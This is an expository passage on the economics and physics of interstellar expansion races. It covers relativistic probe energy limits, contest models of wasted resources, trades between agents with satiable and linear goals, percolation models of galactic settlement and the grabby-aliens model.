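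Robin Hanson agreed in a comment that agents could win a large share of the resources left after the race by competing as hard as everyone else until each star was too far behind the frontier to help. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

Shulman's argument requires the Eudaimonians to value good lives equally whenever they occur. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, a happy life that begins in 10,000 years is worth about 1/22,000 as much as one now, so a Eudaimonian with that rate would rather start enjoying its stars and let the Locusts go ahead. The argument also requires that settled stars can be defended, since otherwise the Eudaimonians could never safely stop putting resources into weapons. Shulman expects the distances between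 stars to help with defense, but does not calculate how much.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* makes a more general version of the same claim about artificial intelligence. Suppose an AI with hostile goals controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If humans can copy any strategy that the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, they should end up with about 99% of that influence. Anyone can copy a strategy of moving quickly, but the resulting race could destroy much of what everyone was racing for, even if the survivors divided the rest evenly.

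### Diminishing returns to speed

Racers gain less from each further increase in speed, because nothing can exceed the speed of light. The energy needed to accelerate a mass *m* is

E = (γ − 1)mc², with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

which rises without limit as *v* approaches *c*, while the travel time falls only towards the time light takes. The table gives figures for a trip of 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Galaxy. The last two columns show how much of the Sun's output it would take to send one replicator to each of 100 billion stars, if the launcher wasted nothing and a perfect rocket that turned matter into light did the braking.

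| Speed | Kinetic energy per kilogram | Travel time (years) | Sunlight for 30-gram replicators | Sunlight for 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ J | 111,111 | 4 seconds | 2 years |
| 0.99c | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J | 101,010 | 1 minute | 32 years |
| 0.999c | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ J | 100,100 | 11 minutes | 355 years |
| 0.9999c | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ J | 100,010 | 1.9 hours | 3,700 years |
| 0.99999c | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ J | 100,001 | 19 hours | 37,000 years |

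Going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes about 3.5 times the energy per kilogram and shortens a 101,010-year trip by 910 years. Going to 0.9999c takes 3.3 times as much again and saves another 90 years, and going to 0.99999c saves nine more. With each step, the extra energy per year saved rises more than thirtyfold. Fuel for braking makes the increase steeper. Even if the craft brakes with a perfect rocket, the launch energy per kilogram delivered rises about elevenfold between 0.99c and 0.999c.

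A racer that depends on starlight also has to spend time collecting energy before launch. Sending the 500-tonne replicators at 0.9999c instead of 0.999c would require collecting the Sun's whole output for another 3,300 years but shorten the trip by only 90 years, so they would arrive later. An agent would avoid this limit if it could turn matter into energy much faster than a star does, or if its probes were very light.

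Dust is more dangerous to probes with less mass. Sandberg estimates the highest survivable speed by comparing the energy of an impact with the energy that holds a probe's atoms together. For the latter he uses the value for diamond, about 66 million joules per kilogram. If the probe hits a grain of 2.5 micrograms, which he considers a plausible hazard, the limit is 13% of light speed for a 30-gram probe, 97% for a 10 kg probe and 99.9994% for a one-tonne probe. These are upper limits, because a probe would probably fail well before an impact broke all its chemical bonds. Fuel and shielding raise the limit by adding mass. At its launch mass of 5 kg, the antimatter probe described earlier would have a limit of about 91%, so its speed of 0.99c is realistic only where such grains are rare, as they may be between galaxies.

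Sending spare probes is a practical way to deal with dust only if each probe can expect to meet few fatal grains. If a probe can expect to meet one on the way, the agent has to send about three for one to get through. With ten expected grains, it has to send 22,000, and with 50, about 5 × 10²¹. Sandberg therefore expects redundancy either to require few extra probes or to be nearly impossible, depending on the route.

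Interstellar gas sets another limit. The thin hydrogen between the stars hits a fast probe like a beam of radiation, delivering 46 kilowatts per square metre at 87% of light speed. On Sandberg's figures, a cube one metre across reaches the melting point of iron at γ = 12.2, or about 99.7% of light speed. A thin rod of the same length with a front of one square centimetre can go up to γ = 96, or about 99.995%. Racers made of ordinary matter would therefore reach a practical speed limit long before they used up the stars available as fuel.

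### When the richer party wins

Below that limit, the richer group wins the race. Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time and can see what the other is doing. The richer group sends probes of the same mass to the same stars and uses its extra resources to make them faster, so it arrives first everywhere. He assumes that nobody can take a star once someone has claimed it, because the owner could destroy the star's resources rather than surrender them.

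The poorer group has a chance if it keeps its plan secret. It can build fewer probes, make them faster and concentrate on the most valuable stars. If a group puts a fraction *f* of its resources into the probes and converts all the rest into energy to accelerate them, the probes reach a speed of c√(1 − f²). Putting half the resources into probes gives 87% of light speed, and putting in a tenth gives 99.5%. The richer group can copy this plan if it finds out in time, but it then has to give up some targets too. Once both groups reach the practical speed limit, having more resources no longer makes a group's probes arrive earlier, but it does let the group send more of them, and each extra probe adds a chance of being the first to get through.

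Launching first is not always an advantage. If a later ship has speed v₂ instead of v₁, a delay of *d* years is worthwhile over a distance *L* when

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d,

with distance in light-years and speeds as fractions of *c*. Over a billion light-years, an improvement of one part in a billion justifies waiting a year. Sandberg suggests that rational competitors might all wait until their technology had stopped improving, after which the richer one would win. Foreseeing this, the poorer one might leave early and in secret.

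A poorer group can also become richer on the way. In Sandberg's example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources flies 200 light-years at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. A rival that could reach only 0.55c first settles the stars around it, then pools their resources for a fast launch, and arrives after 214 years. To win, it must spend between seven and 40 years gathering resources. The example leaves out the time needed to turn new systems into launchers, which he elsewhere puts at about 40 years. With that delay, the rival would arrive second. Over millions of light-years the delay hardly matters and a group that gathers resources first wins easily, but the richer group can also do this.

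The target changes if the rivals are aliens who started somewhere else. Nearby stars are probably still free but few, and the most distant ones are probably taken. Sandberg concludes that an agent should concentrate on distances of about λ^(−1/3), where λ is the rate at which expanding civilisations appear in a given volume of space and time. A later section describes a 2021 model that estimates how far apart loud civilisations are.

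### How much two rivals would burn

In an online exchange in 2026, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that the idea of copying a rival's strategy works only if the total to be won is fixed. In a race for the stars, he argued, the players can reduce the total. He illustrated this with two agents that each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns part of its own half as effort, *c*, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to their effort. Agent A ends up with

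(0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B).

A gains from more effort as long as the next unit wins more resources than it uses. This stops when c_B / (c_A + c_B)² = 1, and since the two agents are identical, each uses 0.25. They split the new galaxy equally and end up with 0.75 each, but they could have had 1.0 each by agreeing not to race. The race uses up half a galaxy in total and doesn't change who owns what.

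Diminishing returns do not reduce the effort agents put into racing in this version. Each agent knows what it will own for any level of effort, so if its utility always rises with its holdings, it picks the effort that gives it the most. That effort is 0.25 whether utility is linear, logarithmic or any other increasing function of holdings. The curvature of the utility function also made no difference to the launch of a single probe.

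The result is different if one agent gets the whole of the second galaxy and the other gets nothing. Suppose A's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A then maximises

p · u(1.5 − c_A) + (1 − p) · u(0.5 − c_A), where p = c_A / (c_A + c_B).

With equal effort on both sides, the best choice satisfies

[u(1.5 − c) − u(0.5 − c)] / 4c = ½[u′(1.5 − c) + u′(0.5 − c)].

The left side is the gain from a slightly better chance of winning, and the right side is the average loss from burning a little more. Under logarithmic utility, the equation gives c = 0.18.

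| Curvature η | Each agent's spending, prize shared | Each agent's spending, winner takes all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

An agent with diminishing returns burns less of its half galaxy on the race because it may lose, and a loser with little left would value each burned star highly. Diminishing returns reduce how much the agents burn but don't end the race, and at η = 2 the two still burn a quarter of a galaxy between them.

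The model's other assumptions matter more. If *n* identical linear agents compete for one galaxy, they spend resources equal to (n − 1)/n of it in total, so ten agents would spend 0.9 of a galaxy to win one. If the prize is large compared with what the agents own, they may spend everything they have. But this formula applies when doubling an agent's effort always doubles its odds. If odds rise only as effort to the power *m*, each of the two linear agents spends m/4 of a galaxy. At m = 0.01, they would spend 1/200 of a galaxy between them.

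Going faster near the limit resembles that last case, because a great deal of extra energy saves very little time. Sandberg's lottery resembles Dai's original case, because doubling the number of probes doubles the odds of winning.

### The dispute over waste

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, to whom Dai was responding, thought that a race without any agreement would burn only a small fraction of resources. He said he had not looked into the question seriously, but he thought an agent could send an absurd number of probes at nearly maximal speed with very few resources, so burning more would not help. Dai first pointed to the energy needed to approach the speed of light. Another participant replied that adding one more nine to a speed of 0.99…9c gives no meaningful advantage, and that by the time anyone has harvested the stars in the middle, the frontier will be far away. Dai accepted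 that his first argument was not conclusive.

He then offered others. Racers could spend on more colony ships and on warships to escort them, where returns might fall more slowly than they do for speed. If direct flights across the universe are impractical, colonies in the middle would always have new targets within range. If colonies could convert matter to energy quickly, perhaps by feeding it to small black holes, they would not have to wait for starlight. He also mentioned war, and the possibility that the value of matter rises faster than its quantity. The disorder that a black hole can absorb grows with the square of its mass, so an agent that wanted to erase as many bits as possible might gain more than twice as much from twice the mass. These increasing returns would give it more reason to fight over each addition.

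Toby Ord said he used to think Hanson was probably right about the waste, but had lowered his credence to about 30% after looking into it over the previous year. He pointed out that Hanson's papers never estimate what fraction of resources a race would consume, and are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. For instance, if racers used only the starlight emitted during the race, they would consume very little. He is right about the starlight, since a race across the Galaxy would last about 100,000 years. In that time, a star like the Sun emits one part in 100,000 of the light it gives off over its 10-billion-year lifetime, and less than a hundred-millionth of its mass-energy.

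Ord also doubted that settlers would evolve into locusts within a galaxy, because reaching every star in one or two hops is probably possible and more efficient. He was more concerned about this happening between galaxies. But he agreed with Dai that battles over each new system might lead to extreme waste even without such evolution, and thought there were no strong arguments yet on either side.

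Sandberg had reached a similar view of speed in 2018. The energy an agent can gather grows with the cube of the distance over which it gathers, so launching at γ = 100 million, far beyond anything a probe of ordinary matter could survive, would mean harvesting a region only 464 times as wide as launching at γ = 2 does. Since the solar system has more than enough resources for a launch at γ = 2, even the larger region is a tiny part of the reachable universe. He makes an exception for racers who have reached the speed limit and send huge numbers of probes to improve their odds, since they can use up any amount of resources. Ord and Dai left the same possibility open, and nobody in the dispute has estimated how many probes a rational racer would send.

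He thinks agents would have to agree on rules before they left in order to settle space safely, because they lose the ability to coordinate once they spread too far apart. He also thinks early conflict could waste a factor of 10³⁰ by using resources before the universe has cooled, though this figure depends on the aestivation argument that Bennett, Hanson and Riedel dispute.

An agreement could prevent the waste, and Greenblatt expected one to be fairly easy to reach because he thought few agents would want expansion for its own sake. Dai replied that an easy agreement can still be a bad one for the more careful side. In his example, A gets a payoff of 3 if it wins, 2 if B wins and 0 if both lose. B gets 3 if it wins and 0 otherwise. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If A passes, B has the same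 three options, except that the button gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

B would press, because a 60% chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and waiting is worth only 1.5. A can work this out in advance. For A, pressing is worth 1.8, passing is worth 1.2 (since B then presses and wins 60% of the time), and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Nobody presses the button and nothing is destroyed, but B gets everything because A cares more about avoiding ruin.

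## Trade between agents with satiable and linear goals

In Dai's game, one agent gives up everything because both want the same prize. Agents with different utility curves often want different resources, so a bargain can leave each with almost everything it could have hoped for. Under such a bargain, probes can also go to galaxies that one agent never wanted.

Differently shaped utility curves alone don't make trade worthwhile. If all stars are equally good, both agents want more of them, and one can gain stars only if the other loses them. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists differences that could still make trade worthwhile for very advanced groups. The groups may prefer different places, or differ in their patience or willingness to take risks. Satiable goals tend to create such differences,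 because an agent that can get nearly all it wants close to home has little reason to put up with distance, delay or danger.

### Near stars for distant galaxies

Suppose two agents share the reachable universe equally. Each holds 50 billion stars in the Milky Way and 10 billion distant galaxies, with 100 billion stars per galaxy. One, the local agent, gets logarithmic utility from stars in the Milky Way and none from other stars. The other, the linear agent, values every star equally. They agree to swap all of the local agent's distant galaxies for the linear agent's half of the Milky Way.

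| | Milky Way stars | Distant galaxies | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local agent before the swap | 50 billion | 10 billion | 24.6 |
| Local agent after the swap | 100 billion | none | 25.3 |
| Linear agent before the swap | 50 billion | 10 billion | 10²¹ |
| Linear agent after the swap | none | 20 billion | 2 × 10²¹ |

The local agent gains 0.69, as it does from any doubling of its useful stars. The linear agent gives up one part in 20 billion of what it had and doubles the rest. It settles all 20 billion distant galaxies, including the 10 billion that the local agent would have left empty without the swap. This is as many as if both agents had been linear. Satiable goals in part of a society therefore do not necessarily reduce how far the society expands.

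The linear agent would accept anything more than half a galaxy for its Milky Way stars. If it traded them for one galaxy, the local agent would own the whole Milky Way and still have 9,999,999,999 galaxies that it didn't want, with nothing left to trade them for. The local agent might leave them empty, but it would lose nothing by giving them to the linear agent. Nash bargaining, a standard rule that picks the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains, leads to the full swap.

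Agents can gain from trade even if they place some value on what they give up. *Stratified Utopia* gives an example in which each side values a different kind of resource a hundred times as much as the other kind. Owning everything would be worth 101 to each side. An equal split of both kinds is worth 50.5 to each, while giving each side all of the kind it prefers is worth 100. In Forethought's version, people with common-sense ideas of a good society get the Milky Way, and people who want as much well-being as possible get every other galaxy.

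Two linear agents with different aims have much less to offer each other. If each owns one galaxy, they can at best double the value each gets, by using both galaxies in a way that suits both agents almost perfectly. Forethought mentions societies that are both very blissful and very wise, but doubts that such hybrids can come close to what each of two linear views considers ideal.

The swap also depends on the local agent not caring what happens far away. If it wanted distant galaxies to stay untouched, it would leave its half of them unsettled, and might even offer Milky Way stars to keep others unsettled too.

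### Safe galaxies for risky ones

Agents can also trade when they want the same galaxies but differ in their attitude to risk. Suppose each of two agents owns ten galaxies known to be empty and has claims to 90 more that aliens may already hold. There is a 50% chance that aliens have taken all the risky galaxies and a 50% chance that they have taken none. A linear agent values its holdings as much as 55 safe galaxies. A logarithmic agent values the same holdings as much as only 31.6 safe galaxies, the square root of 100 × 10.

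If the linear agent gives its ten safe galaxies for 40 risky ones, its expected holdings rise from 55 to 65 galaxies. The logarithmic agent then has 20 safe galaxies and 50 risky ones, which it values as much as 37.4 safe galaxies. Both agents would gain from trading the ten safe galaxies for any number of risky ones between 20 and 60.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) predicts that after trades of this kind, people with diminishing returns to resources would control few of them, because they would exchange distant, uncertain claims for safe ones nearby. The distant galaxies would then belong mostly to the agents most eager to settle them. Selection at the frontier has the same effect, but trade compensates the people who give up their claims.

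Some of these deals are possible only while the outcome is unknown, because afterwards whoever would have to pay has no reason to sign. In an example from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Beth agrees to pay Bill if governments open space resources to private ownership by 2060, and Bill agrees to pay her if they don't. Bill values space resources more linearly than Beth does, so he gets more of them on average and she gets insurance.

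### What a distant galaxy might cost

Early in 2026 the AI researcher Thomas Kwa estimated what an average galaxy would sell for if someone auctioned the distant ones. He guessed, with low confidence, that the price would be equivalent to $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today. For the upper figure he divided the world's assets, about $500 trillion, by 20 billion galaxies. Counting only the $260 trillion that people can readily invest gives $13,000. At $25,000 each, someone with the world's average wealth of about $60,000 could buy roughly two and a half galaxies.

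Kwa sets the lower figure at about 1% of the world's assets because he expects that if the galaxies sold for less, whoever held power 1,000 years later would declare the auction unfair and either cancel the sales or shoot down the owners' probes. He expects a price between the two bounds because some buyers would value a galaxy 10 billion light-years away almost as much as one 5 million light-years away, while others would see little value in either compared with Earth.

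At $250 a galaxy, a society needs few linear agents to buy all 20 billion. People with 1% of the world's wealth could do so, and everyone else could spend all their money on life near home.

Nearby stars are much scarcer. *If the stars were given out today* divides stars in proportion to present wealth, which it puts at $450 trillion. Each dollar of wealth would entitle its owner to about 4.4 million stars if the whole reachable universe were available, but a single star would require $4,500 of wealth if only the Milky Way were. In the Milky Way case, people with less than $10,000 would get an average of 0.16 stars each. If most people wanted their own stars close to home, they would therefore run short, though they could offer in trade their shares of distant galaxies, which they had no other use for.

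Kwa's readers doubted that money invested today would keep its share of the total. One argued that a fortune needs constant management and tends to pass to its managers, or to revolutionaries. Another pointed out that capital earns a return because production needs it, and that its owners might lose this bargaining power once machines could build almost anything. Someone replied that factions with more of the solar system's mass and energy would also have more military power, which might protect their share. Kwa accepted that if most people couldn't earn the average rate of growth on their investments, the very rich or AIs might end up with nearly all the galaxies.

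These objections concern who would own the galaxies. They are weaker reasons to think the galaxies would stay empty, because a new owner with a linear goal would be as eager to settle them as the old one.

A more basic objection is that owning a galaxy billions of light-years away may mean nothing. The buyer could never visit most of these galaxies and return, so it would be paying for the right to decide what happened there. Kwa noted that buyers who wanted to stay in contact would have fewer galaxies to choose from and would pay more for each. Only about an eighth of the 20 billion are close enough for a message to get a reply, and dividing the same $500 trillion among those gives $200,000 each. Galaxies farther out would be cheaper.

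### Paying jointly for what everyone values

One person's wants can also differ in how much their returns diminish. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn point out that economic growth would make wants with diminishing returns cheap to meet. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it would give everyone an income of $40,000 a year. They argue that in a rich enough society, how much people care about a cause such as animal welfare may hardly matter, as long as they care a little.

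Forethought's argument about moral public goods shows how even a little concern for them could decide what happens to distant galaxies. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever provides it. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everybody values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, so if they act alone, they all choose simulations. If they all agree to create civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies of civilisations, each worth a thousandth as much to them as a galaxy of their own simulations, and is a thousand times better off.

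Forethought then adds ordinary needs with diminishing returns. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where *x* is spending on their own basic needs, *y* is spending on simulations of themselves, and *g* is everyone's total spending on the shared good. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them. A dollar for basic needs adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 at $400, so a person acting alone spends $400 on those needs and the rest on simulations. If everyone agrees to match each other's contributions, a dollar given by one person puts $10 billion into the shared good and adds 0.05 to that person's utility. Everyone then stops spending on basic needs at $100 and puts the rest into the shared good.

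| Who decides | Basic needs | Self-simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people, each alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

The result depends on the utility functions. The next table shows the share of all resources that goes to the shared good in a society of a million people under Forethought's other utility functions. The numbers are illustrative.

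| What people want | One owner | Each alone | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both goods linear, shared good worth 1/1,000 as much | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Square root of each, shared good weighted 1/100 | 0.01% | one part in 10 billion | 99% |
| Private wants met by a tenth of each person's equal share, with a very slight linear concern for the shared good | nearly 100% | 90% | 90% |
| A fixed tenth of spending for the shared good | 10% | 10% | 10% |

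Linear private wants are never fully met, so people fund the shared good only if they coordinate. In the third row, private wants can be fully met, and people spend everything left over on the shared good without any agreement. A single owner spends even more on it, because only one person's private wants have to be met. According to Forethought, the last row matches how people give today, since few donate a much larger share of their income when they learn that a charity is unusually effective.

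The third row matters most for expansion. People who want only a few stars for themselves would still use distant galaxies if they cared even slightly, but linearly, about having more good lives there. In the first row, coordination changes what the galaxies are used for, but probes go there with or without it. However, the shared good may also be empty space. Forethought mentions that people might coordinate to keep large regions as nature preserves, and the same mechanism would then stop settlement.

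Coordination is hard because each person does best when everyone else contributes and they don't. People could sign a contract that takes effect only if all of them contribute, but a single refusal would void it. If 90% were enough, each person would hope to be among the 10% who contributed nothing. Forethought also worries that people might alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, to avoid being asked to contribute. It has more confidence in a government that can tax everyone. But voters may agree on something narrower than the good of all. If a nationalist values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as benefits to everyone, a pact with a billion compatriots to benefit the nation is worth ten times as much to them as a pact with 10 billion people to benefit everyone.

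### When the bargain cannot hold

Swapping nearby stars for distant galaxies avoids some of the problems of trading across light-years, because nothing has to be sent back to the Milky Way. The linear agent gives up its stars there and leaves, but it also has to keep its promise not to come back for them. After the swap, it owns 20 billion times as many stars as the local agent, and its goal still gives it a reason to take the Milky Way if a war would use less than a galaxy's worth of resources.

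A local agent that expected this might refuse to let the linear agent's probes leave, and distant galaxies would then stay empty. If the local agent couldn't stop the probes, the linear agent could settle all 20 billion galaxies without keeping its side of the bargain. The local agent would lose its half, but expansion would be unchanged. *Stratified Utopia* gives a lasting division between near and distant resources only about a 5% chance, and rates persistence the least likely of its four premises, at 30%. A commenter on the essay expected any war to end with one side taking everything.

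Threats can spoil a bargain even when everyone keeps their word. An agent with no use for its distant galaxies could threaten to fill them with suffering unless the other party met its demands. Forethought warns that on views where bad outcomes weigh more than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the future's value. Someone with such a view might prefer that nobody reach those galaxies.

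If buyers expect later rulers to seize what they own, they'll pay little and may not send probes. If nobody recognises claims, agents with linear goals have reason to race for unclaimed galaxies and use up resources doing so. Forethought suggests that rival powers could grow at the same pace, with each able to retaliate if the other broke the agreement, or build AI systems that enforced the terms even against their makers. Either arrangement has to be working before one side becomes confident that it can take everything.

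The curvature of an agent's utility function also affects whether it would agree to split resources. In Forethought's example, two powers each expect to end up with either 10,000 units of resources or one, depending on who gains a decisive advantage. With logarithmic utility and even odds, each values that gamble at only 100 units, so both would accept a guaranteed 5,000. A logarithmic power would take the even split even if its chance of winning were about 92%, while a linear power would refuse once its chance rose above one half.

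## How galaxies would be settled and what we should see

Races and bargains decide who gets the stars, but whether anyone reaches a particular star, such as the Sun, depends on how many colonies keep launching ships. Several models follow settlement from colony to colony across a galaxy. Each has a parameter that reflects how often a colony thinks another star is worth having, though none uses a utility function.

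### Colonies that stay at home

Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, treated settlement as a percolation problem, like working out whether water will seep all the way through a porous rock. Ships have a maximum range, and messages take so long that each colony soon develops its own culture. Depending on that culture, the colony either settles the stars within range, with probability P, or never launches a ship.

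P depends partly on how much a colony values another star. A colony with a linear goal always wants one more, so P would be 1 if every colony had such a goal and could build ships. A colony with a satiable goal may not want another star because it already has all the backups it needs.

The outcome changes abruptly at a threshold value of P, which *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (2014) puts at about 0.312 for a cubic grid where each star has six neighbours. Below the threshold, settlement always dies out. At P = 0.1, for example, the home world settles six stars, each of which has a one-in-ten chance of settling up to five more, so a civilisation founds no more than 12 colonies on average. Above the threshold, settlement can spread without limit, but it leaves unsettled pockets surrounded by colonies that settle no further stars, and Earth could be in one of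 these pockets.

These pockets shrink quickly as P rises. The table shows the share of stars whose six neighbours all stay at home, which is (1 − P)⁶.

| Colonies that launch ships | Stars with only stay-at-home neighbours | Number in a galaxy of 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 8.8% | 8.8 billion |
| 1 in 2 | 1.6% | 1.6 billion |
| 90% | 1 in a million | 100,000 |
| 99% | 1 in a trillion | probably none |

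Near the threshold, more stars stay empty than this, because colonies that don't expand can cut off whole groups of stars. According to Wiley, Landis set P at one third, barely above the threshold for a cubic grid. Nothing in the model explains why the true value of P should be so close to the threshold.

The pockets also depend on how many stars are within range. Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman let settlers travel diagonally across the grid, which gives each star up to 26 neighbours. With P still at one third, the share of stars whose neighbours all send out no settlers falls from one in 11 to one in 38,000. In their own 250,000-year simulations, the largest void was about 30 light-years across, according to Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012). *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* leaves open whether voids can answer the Fermi paradox.

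If each of Landis's non-expanding colonies had a one-in-a-million chance per year of starting to send out settlers, settlers would reach an empty star with six such neighbours after only about 170,000 years on average.

### Moving stars and colonies that die

Unlike stars on a grid, real stars drift past each other at about 30 kilometres a second, so a colony with no star in range can wait until one comes closer. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues included this motion in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) and found that settlement crosses the Galaxy in at most 300 million years. Even if ships have very short range, the fastest stars carry colonies along at about 100 kilometres a second.

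They also assumed that settlers can use only some systems, which they call the "Aurora effect" after a Kim Stanley Robinson novel in which a planet that looks habitable turns out to be unfit for settlers. With ships that can travel ten light-years, settlement would spread freely even between motionless stars if at least 38% of systems were usable.

Colonies in this model eventually die, and others can then resettle their systems. Once births and deaths balance, the settled share of usable systems is

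X = 1 − T_L / T_S,

where *T_S* is how long a colony lasts and *T_L* is the average time between its launches. If colonies last a million years and launch every 100,000, settlers occupy 90% of usable systems. If colonies last less than 100,000 years, most die before they can launch, and settlement disappears.

How much a colony values another star affects *T_S*, because Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues count a colony as dead once it permanently stops settling other stars, even if it only lost interest. Their model then treats its system as vacant. That makes sense after an extinction, but colonists who decided they had enough stars would still be living there.

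The chance that no settlers reach a usable system for *t* years is e^(−Xt/T_L). The table below applies the paper's formulas to colonies that last a million years, take 100 years to build a ship, and send it up to ten light-years at 1% of light speed.

| Usable systems | Average time between launches | Share of usable systems settled | Chance of no settlers for 1 million years | Chance of no settlers for 10 million years |
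|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.26 million years | none | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 571,000 years | 43% | 47% | 0.05% |
| 3% | 346,000 years | 65% | 15% | 6 in a billion |
| 10% | 53,000 years | 95% | 2 in 100 million | practically zero |
| 100% | 101 years | 99.99% | practically zero | practically zero |

With these settings, a settled galaxy is likely to have left Earth unvisited for a million years only if about 2% of systems are usable. At 1%, settlement dies out, and at 3%, settlers would probably have reached Earth. Even 2% does not explain ten million years without a visit. The length of time we need to explain depends on how long traces of a settlement would last. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues think a 10,000-year settlement four billion years ago would almost certainly have left no record in Earth's rocks.

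In their simulations, Earth is more likely to be left unsettled than the formula predicts. Usable systems sometimes form clusters by chance, and when a colony in a cluster dies, its neighbors can resettle the system. In one run, a few clusters of tens of systems persisted, and a system had about an 89% chance of going a million years without settlers.

These empty regions all depend on usable systems being scarce. Scarcity is plausible if settlers need a particular kind of planet, but a self-replicating probe needs only rock and starlight, so nearly every system is usable and the last row of the table applies. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also assume that every colony has the same technology and behaviour, and they acknowledge that if colonies varied, the most expansionist ones would dominate. ESA's *Investigating Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a project to simulate competition and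 cooperation among settlers, which most earlier work has left out.

### Loud civilisations

Robin Hanson's 1998 model predicted that a wave of settlers would leave most of the stars it passed untouched. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that some civilisations visibly change everything they hold. These loud, or "grabby", civilisations start at random places and expand at a constant speed until they meet each other. No new civilisation can arise inside their territory and mistake it for empty space.

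The model has three parameters:

| Parameter | Evidence used to fit it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power *n*: how steeply the chance of a loud civilisation rises with time | The timing of life on Earth | 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| Timescale *k*: how soon loud civilisations appear | Our own date, treated as a random draw from the dates when they begin | Within about a factor of two |
| Expansion speed *s* | The absence of altered regions in our sky | More than half the speed of light |

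The power law assumes that some steps are hard, such as the origin of life, meaning that each would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If the path to a loud civilisation has *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to tⁿ. At *n* = 6, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely.

Hanson and colleagues estimate *n* from two periods in Earth's habitable lifetime. On the rare planets where all the hard steps succeed in time, each step takes the same time on average, however difficult it is, and the habitable time left after the last step has the same average. With *e* hard steps, that average is 5.4/(e + 1) billion years, where 5.4 billion years is roughly Earth's total habitable lifetime. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which implies 12.5 hard steps, while the roughly 1.1 billion habitable years Earth has left imply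 3.9. They use 6 as a cautious middle value.

With a power that high, most advanced life should appear long after us. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting 2,000 times as long, and a planet that stays habitable for longer is far more likely to complete every step. If such planets can produce civilisations, humans are among the first 1% to arrive. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that loud civilisations will eventually fill the universe, so anyone who finds it looking empty must have appeared before then.

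They infer the speed by reasoning that fast expanders give little warning. Ignoring the expansion of space, a civilisation that starts a billion light-years away and moves at half the speed of light is visible to us for a billion years before it arrives. At 99% of light speed, it is visible for only about ten million years. Few observers live during so short a period, so most would see an empty sky. Speeds below a third of light speed fit the evidence badly.

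The fitted model implies that loud civilisations now control 40% to 50% of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the model's galaxy density, neighbours would start roughly 370 million to 2.5 billion light-years apart. This matters a great deal to an agent with a linear goal, because rivals would take at least 99.8% of the 20 billion galaxies it could reach in an empty universe.

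### Quiet civilisations and the question of motive

The model also gives limits on quiet civilisations, which never expand or expand without causing visible change. Suppose each lasts a million years. We should expect one to be active in our Galaxy now only if there are more than ten million quiet civilisations for every loud one. We should expect one to have existed at any time in the Galaxy's past only if the ratio exceeds 10,000. These figures assume loud civilisations expand at the speed of light. At half that speed, the required ratios fall to about 2.5 million and 1,250.

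An explanation based on satiable goals can therefore leave us with living neighbours only if at most one civilisation in several million turns loud. We can't tell from this ratio what holds the others back, because they include civilisations that die out or never learn to travel.

Hanson and colleagues rely on the kind of selection described in Hanson's 1998 model, and say little about what any particular civilisation wants. They point out that species, cultures and organisations on Earth have tended to spread into empty territory when they could. They allow for a large majority of civilisations with diminishing returns to resources, but assume that the loud minority never stops expanding. They mention a possible refinement in which parts of a civilisation die or lose interest in expanding.

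The weakest part of the argument is its premise that humans are early. Most long-lived stars are red dwarfs, and their flares and their planets' close orbits may make advanced life impossible there. If no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, our date falls somewhere in the first tenth of arrivals at *n* = 6, which hardly needs explaining. Hanson and colleagues reply that ruling out red dwarfs assumes advanced life has to arise much as it did on Earth, when it might also arise on ocean worlds, for example, where most of the usual objections to red dwarfs matter less.

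That reply is reasonable, but nobody has found life on any planet orbiting a red dwarf. Without the puzzle of our early arrival, the model loses its main evidence that loud civilisations exist. The empty sky can't replace that evidence, because it was already used to choose the model's expansion speed.

### Expansion without visible change

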